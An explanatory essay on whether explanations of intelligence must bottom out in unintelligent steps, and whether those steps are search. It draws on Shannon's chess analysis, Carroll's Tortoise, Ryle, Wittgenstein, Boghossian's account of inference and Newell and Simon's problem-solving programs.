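# Does human reasoning rest on simpler processes such as search? The regress argument and its use in debates about machine thought

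## What the regress argument says and what counts as search

The regress argument holds that nobody can explain intelligence by endlessly appealing to intelligent parts, so an explanation of reasoning must eventually reach steps that need no intelligence. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have used it, often in disputes over whether machines think. Some add that these simple steps are a kind of search, which means trying candidates and selecting among them, and conclude that human thought and machine search do not differ in kind.

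Suppose a chess grandmaster studies a position for a few minutes and finds a strong move. Saying that she has a faculty of chess judgement, which surveys the position and picks out the best move, doesn't explain how she found it. The faculty now does everything she did, and how it does so is just as puzzling. Adding a second judge inside the first would leave the same problem. Philosophers call an inner part of this sort a homunculus, Latin for "little man".

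### Vicious and harmless regresses

An infinite regress is an endless series in which each item depends on a further item of the same kind. Many regresses are harmless. For example, the axioms of arithmetic imply that every natural number has another natural number as its successor, and so that there are infinitely many numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* notes that few people have found this worrying, because nobody had reason to expect finitely many numbers.

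A vicious regress defeats the explanation that generates it. In the encyclopedia's example, Anne has a bag of sugar because she borrowed it from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain ends with somebody who owned a bag, Anne's sugar came from that person, who now has one bag fewer. If the chain never ends, Anne has gained a bag that nobody has lost, so the sugar has come from nowhere.

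The phrase "turtles all the way down" comes from a story in which the Earth rests on a giant turtle, that turtle rests on another, and so on for ever. People use it for explanations that only raise the same question again. Each turtle holds up whatever is on top of it, but that doesn't explain why the whole stack stays up.

Whether a regress is vicious can depend on the question it is meant to answer. The metaphysician Ricki Bliss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that an endless chain can explain why each member has a property without explaining why anything has it at all. The regress of inner judges fits this pattern. "Her faculty of judgement chose well" is an answer of sorts to why the grandmaster chose well, but it doesn't explain how anything manages to choose well, because every judge in the chain already does. A theory of intelligence has to answer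 that more general question.

Whether a regress follows also depends on how the explanation uses the next item. The philosopher Bob Hale distinguishes explanations that rely on the next item having the property from those in which it merely happens to have it. Suppose a clerk works out chess moves by hand, following written orders to add two numbers, compare two others and copy the result. The clerk is intelligent, but the explanation of the chosen move relies only on the adding, comparing and copying, so it doesn't require a theory of the clerk's wider intelligence. If the explanation instead relied on an inner judge who picks good moves by good judgement, that judgement would need explaining too.

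Daniel Nolan, in *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* (2001), argues that regresses can be vicious for several different reasons, and that some are bad only on grounds of parsimony, because they assume too much. An endless series of inner judges would fail for more than one reason. A head has room for only so many parts, but the bigger problem is that adding judges doesn't explain good judgement. Even if three nested judges fit, the theory would gain nothing from the outer two if the innermost one picked good moves by unexplained good judgement.

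In the theory of knowledge, many philosophers end the regress of reasons with basic beliefs, which are justified, but not by any other belief. The parallel for intelligence would be an inner judge whose intelligence is basic and has no explanation. The regress argument about intelligence is supposed to end instead with parts that have no intelligence at all.

### Search through a game tree

To search is to produce candidate solutions or steps, evaluate them and keep some. The standard example is chess, where the present position is the root of a tree. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, each legal reply is a branch from there, and so on. The number of branches at each position is the branching factor, *b*. The number of moves the tree runs ahead, counting each side's move separately, is its depth, *d*. The tree has about *b* to the power *d* positions at depth *d*. This number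 is approximate because *b* varies from one position to the next.

If *b* = 35 and *d* = 5, the bottom row of the tree holds 35⁵ = 52,521,875 positions. A person who judged two of them every second, day and night, would need about 304 days to judge them all.

| Depth | Positions at that depth | Time at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 18 seconds |
| 2 | 1,225 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 42,875 | 6 hours |
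| 4 | 1,500,625 | 9 days |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 304 days |

Small changes in *b* greatly change the number of positions. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) put the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30, based on the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's averages from a large number of master games. With that figure, the bottom row falls to 24.3 million positions and 141 days. Neither value of *b* makes it feasible to search to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a game of 40 moves by each side has 10¹²⁰ variations, and that a machine examining one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

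A player or a program therefore has to stop early and estimate. An evaluation function scores a position without looking further ahead. In Shannon's example, each side gets 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It loses half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is one side's total minus the other's. If White is a rook ahead but has one more isolated pawn than Black and ten fewer legal moves, the score is 5 − 0.5 − 1 = 3.5 in White's favour. The smaller weights were Shannon's rough guesses. He also warned that the score is meaningless in the middle of an exchange, such as when White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back.

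The program chooses a move by working backwards from the scores at the bottom of the tree. Shannon drew a small example in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1. This alternation between the lowest and highest scores is called minimax.

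A heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts down the search but doesn't guarantee success, such as looking only at checks, captures and threats. If a heuristic picks out 5 of the 35 moves at every turn, the bottom row has 3,125 positions and the tireless person finishes in 26 minutes. But the best move may be among the 30 she ignored. Shannon noted that a move which leaves a piece open to capture can look bad at first and often proves very strong. Savings on this scale occur in practice. Simon and Seirawan (1997), in *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, put the average branching factor of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, at perhaps four or five. Part of that saving came without risk from the alpha-beta algorithm, which skips only lines that cannot change the choice of move.

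The simplest form of search is generate-and-test, in which one process proposes candidates and another accepts or rejects them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, defined problems in these terms in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). Stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it means generating something that passes the test. On the chess tree, the generator lists the legal moves at the root, which is easy. Everything below those moves belongs to the test, because the program explores the replies to find out how good each first move is.

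### Choosing without search, and search without error

Some ways of choosing a move fall outside the definition. Shannon described a very weak player that lists the legal moves and picks one at random, without evaluating any of them. He also considered a "dictionary" that gives the correct move for every possible position, with roughly 10⁴³ entries. Nobody could build it, but a machine that had one could look up each move without searching during the game. If the entries had come from a full search of the tree, though, the quality of the machine's moves would still depend on that earlier search.

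Nim is closer to the border of what counts as search. Players take turns removing matches from one pile at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. The player about to move loses against correct play if every column has an even number of ones when the pile sizes are written in binary. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of 3. A machine that applies this rule to the result of each available move is still searching, but only one move deep, however long the game is.

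Newell and Simon used "search" more broadly than most. Consider the equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 15. One could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until both sides are equal, which happens at 4. A pupil who knows some algebra subtracts 2X from both sides, then subtracts 3, then divides by 3, and each step brings the expression nearer to the form "X equals a number". The *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* treats this too as search, with a branching factor of one, though it acknowledges that the process contains no error and so is not trial and error. If a sequence of steps with no rejected candidate counts as search, so do a great many procedures, which makes the thesis that reasoning is search easier to defend but less informative.

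### The three claims

People arguing about machine thought often move from one to another of three claims without saying so. The stopping claim is that an explanation of reasoning must end in steps that need no intelligence. The search claim is that those steps either are search or were produced by it, as with the chess dictionary. The same-kind claim is that human thought and machine search therefore do not differ in kind.

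A pocket calculator shows how the stopping claim can hold where the search claim fails. In decimal terms, adding 47 and 38 means adding 7 and 8, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding it to 4 and 3, which gives 85. A simple circuit can do each of these steps. The calculator never tries a candidate answer, such as 84, and rejects it. An engineer could build an adding machine that does search, by counting up from zero and subtracting 38 from each number until the result is 47. It would also reach 85, on the eighty-sixth try. Simple steps and a correct answer therefore don't establish whether a process searches.

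The search claim can likewise be true while the same-kind claim is false. A locksmith who does not know the combination of a four-digit lock can try its 10,000 settings in order until it opens, and so can a small motor that turns the dials. They may try exactly the same settings. But the locksmith knows what a lock is, wants the door open, and will fetch a drill if somebody inside shouts for help. Someone who regards these as differences of kind can agree that both search but deny that the motor does what the locksmith does, while someone who looks only at the procedure will find no difference. The same-kind claim needs a standard for what makes two processes the same in kind, and the definition of search does not supply one. Two processes can also be the same in kind without involving search. For example, a pupil and a calculator may add by the same method of carrying.

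Shannon wrote that skilful chess is generally considered to require thinking, so a machine that played well would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to restrict their concept of thinking further.

### What a person does and what her neurons do

We can say that a grandmaster considered a knight sacrifice and rejected it, or that some cells in her brain fired and made others more active. Both descriptions may be true of the same second, but words that suit one need not suit the other, since no single neuron considers a sacrifice.

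Shannon's program can be described at two levels in this way, and every step is open to inspection. It represents the board as 64 numbers, with 2 for a white knight and −2 for a black one. It consists of elementary orders, such as adding the contents of memory boxes 372 and 451 and putting the sum in box 133. In chess terms, the program lists the moves, tries each one and keeps the best, while its individual orders add, compare and copy numbers. No single order proposes or rejects a move, so the most basic steps of a searching machine are not themselves searches. A defender of the search claim therefore has to say at which level the search takes place.

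The level is harder to settle with people. A grandmaster may report that she saw the move at once and looked at no others. Her report is good evidence of what she did consciously, but much weaker evidence of what her brain did. In a 1997 newspaper article, partly reprinted in Afflictor's *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think Is Like Saying An Airplane*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott responded to the remark that grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, as Deep Blue did. When he asked people how they knew this, they usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of considering so many options. He replied that people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. His reply counters one argument against a hidden search but gives no evidence for it, and McDermott himself tended to agree that grandmasters search differently from the machine.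 But a grandmaster who reports trying three moves in turn and keeping the last has searched, whatever her neurons were doing.

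## Rules that need further rules: Carroll, Ryle and Wittgenstein

A theory of reasoning can run into a regress even if it posits no inner judges. Suppose people reason by following rules, and one rule lets them infer "the streets are wet" from "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet". They still have to apply the rule, and they can do so well or badly. If applying a rule well meant following a second rule about how to apply the first, the second would need a third, and so on.

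### Carroll's Tortoise

The best-known version is a comic dialogue, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1895. Carroll, who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, taught mathematics at Oxford. In the dialogue, Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise, who asks him to write down part of an argument from Euclid:

- A: Things that equal the same thing equal each other.
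- B: Two sides of this triangle equal the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing link:

- C: If A and B are true, so is Z.

The Tortoise grants C as soon as it is in the notebook. He now accepts three premises and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, which he might fail to see:

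- D: If A, B and C are true, so is Z.

The Tortoise grants D as well, and then asks for E, which has A, B, C and D as its conditions. When the narrator passes by some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more. Each new premise is longer than the last because it mentions all the earlier ones. Carroll contrasts this with their famous race, in which the distances keep shrinking and Achilles does arrive.

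The Tortoise agrees to everything Achilles writes down but never draws a conclusion. The rule here is modus ponens, which allows a reasoner to go from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Adding this rule to the list of premises only makes the list longer, and somebody still has to get from the longer list to Q. A rule of inference therefore can't function merely as another premise. For this reason, logicians distinguish a formal system's axioms, which are formulas, from its rules, which permit writing down new formulas. Without rules, nobody could prove anything beyond the axioms.

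Achilles makes an early mistake when he agrees that a reader who accepts A and B, but not C, is under no logical necessity to accept Z. Z follows from A and B whether or not anybody has accepted C. The endless list of hypotheticals is then harmless, because although all of them are true, a reasoner can infer Z without considering any. The regress is vicious only if she has to accept each one before inferring Z.

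This answer explains why the argument is valid, but not what happens when a person sees that it is valid and comes to believe Z, which a theory of reasoning has to describe. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction that shares the dialogue's title, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that no reply to the dialogue appeared in Carroll's lifetime, though logicians had immediately answered another of his paradoxes the year before.

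### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle applied the same reasoning to intelligent action in general. His target was a view he called intellectualism, on which an act is intelligent only because an inner act of considering some rule or truth comes first and steers it. He attacked it in a lecture of November 1945, which Ryle (1946) published as *Knowing How and Knowing That*, and again in his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). The argument runs as follows:

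1. An act is intelligent only if the agent has first considered a suitable rule, and has done so intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself an act.
3. So she must already have considered, intelligently, another rule about how to consider the first, and before that another, without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of acts before starting to act.
5. So if premise 1 were true, nobody could ever act intelligently.
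6. People do act intelligently, so premise 1 is false.

Without the words "and has done so intelligently", the series could stop at the first act of considering. Ryle included this condition because people can think about a rule stupidly, and a muddled thought about a good rule doesn't make the next chess move clever. He compared the intellectualist's agents to people who can get money only by borrowing. If nobody had any to begin with, nobody could get a loan. The same problem arose in the example of Anne's bag of sugar.

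Ryle also described a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule, tactic and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still play badly. The right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see that it fits the position or how to use it. A further maxim about when to use the others would not solve the problem, because he could memorize that one too without being able to apply it.

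In the lecture, Ryle recasts Carroll's Tortoise as a pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. His teacher supplies the hypothetical that connects them, the pupil adds it to the premises, and he still can't see it. Ryle said he had met no successful attempt to solve the puzzle. In his view, knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to do something, namely how to move from some facts to others. A person can have this ability without having heard of formal logic. Logicians later write the rule down as a description of good reasoning and use it to teach beginners.

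So Ryle's regress ends in an intelligent performance that no earlier performance has to guide, rather than in steps that need no intelligence. He insisted that applying a rule is an exercise of intelligence. He also distinguished drill, which gives a recruit automatic habits such as marching, from training, which teaches him to read a map and correct his own mistakes. Premises 1 to 6 rule out one explanation of intelligence, but they leave open whether a map-reader's skill consists of simpler steps that are not intelligent.

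### Judgement and interpretation

Immanuel Kant had noticed the problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He used "judgement" for the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. He argued that any general instructions logic gave for doing this would be further rules, and applying those would again take judgement. He concluded that judgement is a talent which people can exercise but cannot acquire from instruction. A doctor may know enough medical rules to teach them and still misapply them to a particular patient, much like Ryle's chess player.

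Hertzberg (2023) points out in *Acting Automatically* that a person following a furniture manual has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use it. If every skill needed its own instructions, applying the manual would require a second manual, and so on. Hertzberg, who also finds the argument in Schopenhauer, concludes that people must be able to use some skills without instructions.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's version, in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), concerns what a rule requires. A teacher asks a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he took the order to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The teacher can explain again, but the pupil could take the new explanation in an unexpected way too.

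Wittgenstein used "interpretation" to mean replacing one expression of a rule with another. If grasping a rule always required interpreting it, every interpretation would need another, and the order "add 2" would never determine what to write after 1000. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which is shown in what people call following the rule or going against it in particular cases. A pupil who writes 1002 normally does so without considering different readings of "add 2".

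Wright (2012) connects this with Carroll. On what he calls the Modus Ponens model, a rule is a conditional that requires, permits or forbids an act when some condition holds, and following it means making an inference. For the pupil, the conditional would be "if the last number was *n*, write *n* + 2". The last number was 1000, so he infers that he should write 1002. But if making an inference also means following a rule, this inference depends on another, and Carroll's regress starts again. At least some rule-following therefore can't consist in drawing conclusions from a rule. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a regress of this kind to argue against artificial intelligence.

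### Does using knowledge take a separate act?

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the idea that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, sets out their reply to Ryle and disputes it. Stanley and Williamson argue that Ryle's regress needs two assumptions, first that whoever does something knows how to do it, and second that whoever uses knowledge of a fact must perform a separate act of contemplating that fact.

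Stanley and Williamson hold that the first assumption fails for some things people do. Hannah digests her food, but she doesn't know how to digest it, and if she wins a fair lottery, she doesn't know how to win lotteries. The assumption is plausible only for intentional actions. They reject the second assumption outright, following an earlier article by Carl Ginet. Someone who knows there is a door in front of her can act on that knowledge without stating it, even silently to herself. One could save the second assumption by allowing contemplation to be an automatic process, as digestion is. But then contemplating a fact would not be an intentional action, so the first assumption would not cover it and the regress would stop there.

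Noë answers that people may contemplate facts unconsciously, and that an unconscious act can still be something a person does, unlike digestion. If so, introspection can't rule out the contemplation, but this gives no reason to believe that it takes place. Noë offers a related regress about concepts rather than defending Ryle's as it stands. To grasp the thought that the door is red, a person needs the concept of red. If having a concept always meant grasping further thoughts, nobody could grasp a first one. So at some point having the concept must consist in an ability, such as being disposed to call the right things red.

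Ryle and the intellectualists disagree less than their slogans suggest. Stanley and Williamson escape the regress by denying that a separate act of considering must come before intelligent action, which is what Ryle wanted to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* makes the related point that Ryle denied intelligence requires special inner acts, and that this should not be recast as an argument about the mental states later intellectualists have in mind. Brandt (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, also finds the contrast less clear than philosophers commonly assume, and faults Stanley and Williamson for not giving a clear account of what knowing how is.

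A stronger defence of Ryle concerns how the right piece of knowledge comes to mind. In a 2011 book, Stanley granted that a person can bring knowledge to mind well or badly, but said this happens automatically and so is neither intelligent nor stupid. Weatherson (2017), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, disagrees. In his example, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, and parties with Jack usually go wrong. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and says the party will be fine. Weatherson thinks it was smart of her to think of Jack, and that it would have been stupid to check for an alien invasion. Forgetting a friend's birthday is also automatic, yet people still call it stupid or blame the person who forgot.

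If Weatherson is right, the claim that every intelligent act needs an earlier triggering of relevant knowledge leads to a regress, because triggering knowledge well is itself intelligent and would need an earlier triggering. Stanley could reply that Suzy's memory merely worked well, as a stomach might, without being intelligent. Weatherson rejects that distinction because he thinks intelligence just is the cognitive system working well. Ordinary uses of "smart" can't settle the dispute, but it affects where an explanation may stop. On Weatherson's view, an automatic step may still be intelligent, so tracing Suzy's answer back to an automatic memory does not yet reach anything that needs no intelligence.

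Weatherson agrees with Stanley that knowing something can include being disposed to act on it, so he doesn't treat knowledge as inert in the way the lines in Achilles' notebook are. But he argues that someone can have the relevant knowledge and still lack skill. For example, Alice has spent a lot on video equipment that works badly. She knows all the relevant facts, including that the money is gone and that it should play no part in deciding whether to replace the equipment. Yet she can't stop thinking about the money and takes far too long to decide.

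### What happens when somebody draws a conclusion

The same problem arises for the smallest steps of reasoning. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of a man who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. The man knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Boghossian asks what makes this an inference. It is not enough that one belief causes another. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The second thought comes from the first and depends on what the first is about, but the man doesn't hold that his fun is evidence of suffering.

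Boghossian therefore proposes the Taking Condition, which says that to infer, a person must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. The depressive doesn't meet this condition, but the man with the shoes does, at least tacitly, even if the thought "rain last night supports wet streets" never crosses his mind.

The condition brings back Carroll's regress in two places. First, the man has to arrive at his view that the premises support the conclusion, and if he infers it, he must also take the premises of that inference to support it. Second, he must get from this view to the conclusion, which looks like another inference, and the Tortoise asked for D at this same step.

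Boghossian once thought these problems were unsolvable but now thinks both have answers. In basic cases, he says, people find it obvious, without inferring it, that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true. To answer the second problem, he compares the reasoner to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. When the ball comes to his left, he hits a backhand without reasoning from his intention to the stroke. The comparison is good, but it relies on accepting Ryle's point that something general can guide an act with no further reasoning in between. It doesn't explain what in the player turns the intention into a stroke.

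Others keep the idea of taking but change what it consists in. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum start from transitions between thoughts that follow rules built into the architecture of the mind, which the reasoner doesn't have to read. They argue that such a transition is enough for implicit taking, and that explicit taking adds a disposition to endorse the step. According to *Inference without Regress*, a person who understands the premises and the conclusion well enough sees that the conclusion must be true, and needs no further piece of knowledge. One can also say that the man takes the rain to support wet streets in the act of concluding that they are wet, so he doesn't first have to enter a separate state and then move from it to the conclusion.

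Another response is to give up the condition. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's paper, concluded that philosophers should drop it. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* holds that a person may treat the premises as support only in the trivial sense that she infers the conclusion from them. This removes the regress but leaves the case of the depressive unexplained. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference (2014)* also rejects the condition and proposes a different test, that a theory of inference should explain why it would be absurd to think "it rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so".

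All these accounts allow some step that does not depend on a further inference, but they differ on whether that step is an intuition, an act of understanding or a feature of mental architecture. The Taking Condition does not specify how intelligent this last step has to be. An intuition that premises support a conclusion seems to require intelligence, while a built-in transition might require none.

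### A conditional in a computer's memory

A small program illustrates the second possibility. Let 1 stand for "it rained last night" and 2 for "the streets are wet". Memory box 10 holds a 1, which records that it rained last night. Boxes 20 and 21 hold 1 and 2, which together record "if it rained last night, the streets are wet". Box 11 is empty and reserved for a conclusion.

With only these numbers in memory, box 11 stays empty. Storing the Tortoise's C in boxes 30 to 32, and D in the boxes after that, would make no difference. Suppose we add two orders, one to compare box 10 with box 20 and one to copy box 21 into box 11 if they match. When the processor runs them, it finds a 1 in boxes 10 and 20 and puts a 2 in box 11, so the machine has gone from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q".

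The two orders are also numbers in memory, and they do nothing until the processor carries them out. A counter holds the address of the next order. Circuits fetch that order, its digits switch some connections on and others off, the comparison or copying takes place, and the counter moves on. The processor does this because of how it is built, without looking up a rule. Some processors break each order down with a smaller stored program, called microcode, but circuits carry out the microcode, so it adds one layer and doesn't start a regress.

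The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the comparison with computers against Ryle. As Tanney (2009) explains in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, Fodor pointed out that a computer has to translate a programming language before it can use it, whereas engineers build the machine so that its physical states match its machine language. Fodor thought the mind might have an innate inner language that, like machine language, needs no translation. Tanney objects that this shows at most how a regress could stop, and gives no reason to think that people need such inner operations to act intelligently.

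She is right about what follows from the two-line program. It proves that a chain of rules can end in steps that require neither intelligence nor consulting a rule, but not that the man's conclusion about the streets ended that way. Proving that would require evidence about people, or an argument that no other ending could explain intelligence.

Tanney also objects that a mechanism is not a standard. As a child she put a cup of milk into a cookie mixture when the recipe called for a tablespoon. The recipe didn't prevent the mistake, but it showed that she had made one. If a faulty circuit put a 3 in box 11, the laws of physics would describe the fault as well as they describe normal working, and only somebody who knew what the program was for could call the result wrong. Boghossian excludes machines from inference on related grounds, because people hold reasoners, but not machines, responsible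 for reasoning badly. He says explicitly that he chose this sense of "inference" for the theory of knowledge. If the same-kind claim is judged by this sense, it is false of today's machines, however closely their steps resemble ours.

None of this depends on search. Like the pocket calculator, the program never generates a candidate answer that it might discard. A machine that tried a thousand stored conditionals in turn until one applied would be searching, but the Tortoise could raise the same challenge, and the answer would still be that the processor carries out the step.

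Weatherson does describe something like search when he discusses the painter Whistler's quick retort to Oscar Wilde. He supposes that Whistler's mind came up with a short list of replies and picked the best. But his reason is that there are too many possible replies for anyone to survey, even unconsciously, and he adds that how many Whistler considered is an empirical question.

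## Newell and Simon's theory that people solve problems by search

From 1956 on, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that people solve problems by heuristic search, and that a program that searches the same way can explain how they do it. They worked with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation. Their work is the most detailed early attempt to support the claim that people solve problems by search with evidence about people, but their terms are so broad that part of the claim may be true by definition.

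### The Logic Theorist

In *The Logic Theory Machine*, Newell and Simon (1956) described a program for discovering proofs in symbolic logic, soon known as the Logic Theorist. They contrasted the systematic algorithms of ordinary computing with the program's heuristic methods, which resemble the ones people use.

A proof in logic is a sequence of expressions, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem or something that follows from previous lines by a rule. The rules say which steps are allowed but not which to take. The Logic Theorist mostly worked backwards from the expression it had to prove, using four methods:

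- Substitution: find a known theorem that turns into the target when its letters are replaced.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a theorem "A implies B" and try to prove A.
- Forward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find "a implies b" and try to prove "b implies c".
- Backward chaining: to prove "a implies c", find "b implies c" and try to prove "a implies b".

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) follows the program through a proof of "p implies p". The program first tries substitution, which fails because no known theorem is similar enough. It then tries detachment and finds a theorem that can be rewritten as "p implies (p implies p)", so proving p would be enough. But p stands for any statement, true or false, so it can't be proved. Finally, the program tries forward chaining and finds "p implies (p or p)", which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove,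 and that is an axiom. This process is a search because the program produced candidates, rejected some and kept one.

Newell, Shaw and Simon gave their program, the Logic Theorist, the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and then the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The program stored each theorem it proved, which helped it greatly with later ones. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, in fifteen minutes with only the axioms and Theorem 2.03, and not at all with the axioms alone. People also do better when they have solved useful intermediate problems or received a hint.

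Newell and colleagues took the Logic Theorist's success as strong evidence for their theory of human thinking, because nobody had specified any other processes that could do the task, apart from brute force. They estimated that their main brute-force alternative would need hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. But the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems within minutes by using fixed rules to break each formula into simpler ones, without running into dead ends (Wang 1960). So a machine can do this task without heuristic search, and success at the task can't establish how people do it.

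Simon and Newell, who invented the program, later adopted a stricter standard themselves. In *Human Problem Solving*, an article on the state of their theory in 1970, they wrote that a program explains human problem solving only to the extent that it finds solutions by the same processes as people do. They called the early evidence about process slender.

The Logic Theorist better supports the claim that the regress stops. Simon and Newell warned that the word "search" might lead readers to imagine a homunculus inside the head doing the searching. The program searches by reading, writing, storing, erasing and comparing patterns, which a computer can do without understanding logic. If the theory had relied on an unexplained ability to find good proofs, nobody could have written it as a program and run it.

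### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver, which followed in about 1957, separated methods that might work on many problems from facts about a particular one. Its main method was means-ends analysis, in which the program looks for a difference between the present situation and the goal and chooses an action that tends to reduce it. In outline:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal. If they match, stop.
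2. Pick the most important difference and look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is possible, take it and return to step 1.
4. If something prevents the action, make removing the obstacle a new goal, and apply the whole procedure to that goal first.
5. If no action works, abandon this goal and go back to an earlier choice.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how goals nest inside one another. Three disks lie on the left peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move them all to the right peg. She may move only the top disk on a peg and may never put a disk on a smaller one. Suppose the program ranks differences by disk size.

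| Difference | Action that would remove it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large disk is not on the right | Large to right | Blocked; new goal: small and medium to middle |
| Medium disk is not in the middle | Medium to middle | Blocked; new goal: small to right |
| Small disk is not on the right | Small to right | Move 1 |
| Medium disk is not in the middle | Medium to middle | Move 2 |
| Small disk is not in the middle | Small to middle | Move 3 |
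| Large disk is not on the right | Large to right | Move 4 |
| Medium disk is not on the right | Medium to right | Blocked; new goal: small to left |
| Small disk is not on the left | Small to left | Move 5 |
| Medium disk is not on the right | Medium to right | Move 6 |
| Small disk is not on the right | Small to right | Move 7 |

Seven moves is the minimum. The program never moves a disk the wrong way because it ranks the disks by size, which suits this puzzle, and somebody had to give it that ranking.

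Means-ends analysis works less well when reaching the goal requires moving away from it for a while. In one river-crossing puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. At one point, two people must return to the starting bank. Solvers often get stuck there, as we would expect if they choose moves by how much closer each one brings them to the goal. Such mistakes are better evidence of how people solve problems than correct answers are.

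### Thinking aloud about DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Simon regarded such programs as psychological theories. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in a chapter of the *Elgar Companion to Herbert Simon*, quote him as denying that it was a metaphor to call the mind a computer. They also recall his 1957 prediction that within ten years most psychological theories would take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. To test such a theory, he and Newell needed a record of the steps a person took, not just her answers.

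They often used a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D = 5.

Nine letters remain for nine digits, which makes 9! = 362,880 possible assignments. A person who tried them blindly, at ten seconds each, would need 42 days to get through them all. She can do much better by reasoning about the columns:

1. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T = 0 and she carries 1.
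2. In the next column, L + L + 1 is odd, so R is odd.
3. In the leftmost column, 5 + G, perhaps with a carry, equals R. G can't be 0, so R is greater than 5, which leaves 7 or 9.
4. In the column next to it, O + E gives O again. So E is either 0 with no carry coming in, or 9 with a carry of 1. T is already 0, so E = 9, and this column passes a 1 to the leftmost.
5. R can't be 9 as well, so R = 7. Then 5 + G + 1 = 7, so G = 1.
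6. A + A, with any carry, ends in 9. This needs a carry of 1, and A must be 4 or 9. Since 9 is taken, A = 4.
7. L + L + 1 must then end in 7 and be more than 10, so L = 8.
8. N + 7 must equal B + 10, so N is three more than B. Of the remaining digits 2, 3 and 6, only N = 6 and B = 3 fit, which leaves O = 2.

The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. She rejected several candidates along the way, such as 9 for R and 0 for E, so this still counts as search. Each rejected digit ruled out thousands of complete assignments that she never had to write down. Newell and Simon use the term "problem space" for the set of situations a solver can represent, together with the actions that lead from one to another. She searched a space of partial knowledge, such as "R is odd and greater than 5", rather than the space of complete assignments of digits to letters.

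For their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they worked on logic problems, chess positions and puzzles like this one. They transcribed the recordings and cut the text into short phrases. From these they inferred what the person knew at each moment and which operation changed it, such as working through a column, listing the possible values of a letter or assigning a digit. They drew a graph in which each point was a state of knowledge and each link was an operation. When someone reached a contradiction and went back to an earlier state, the graph started a new line from there.

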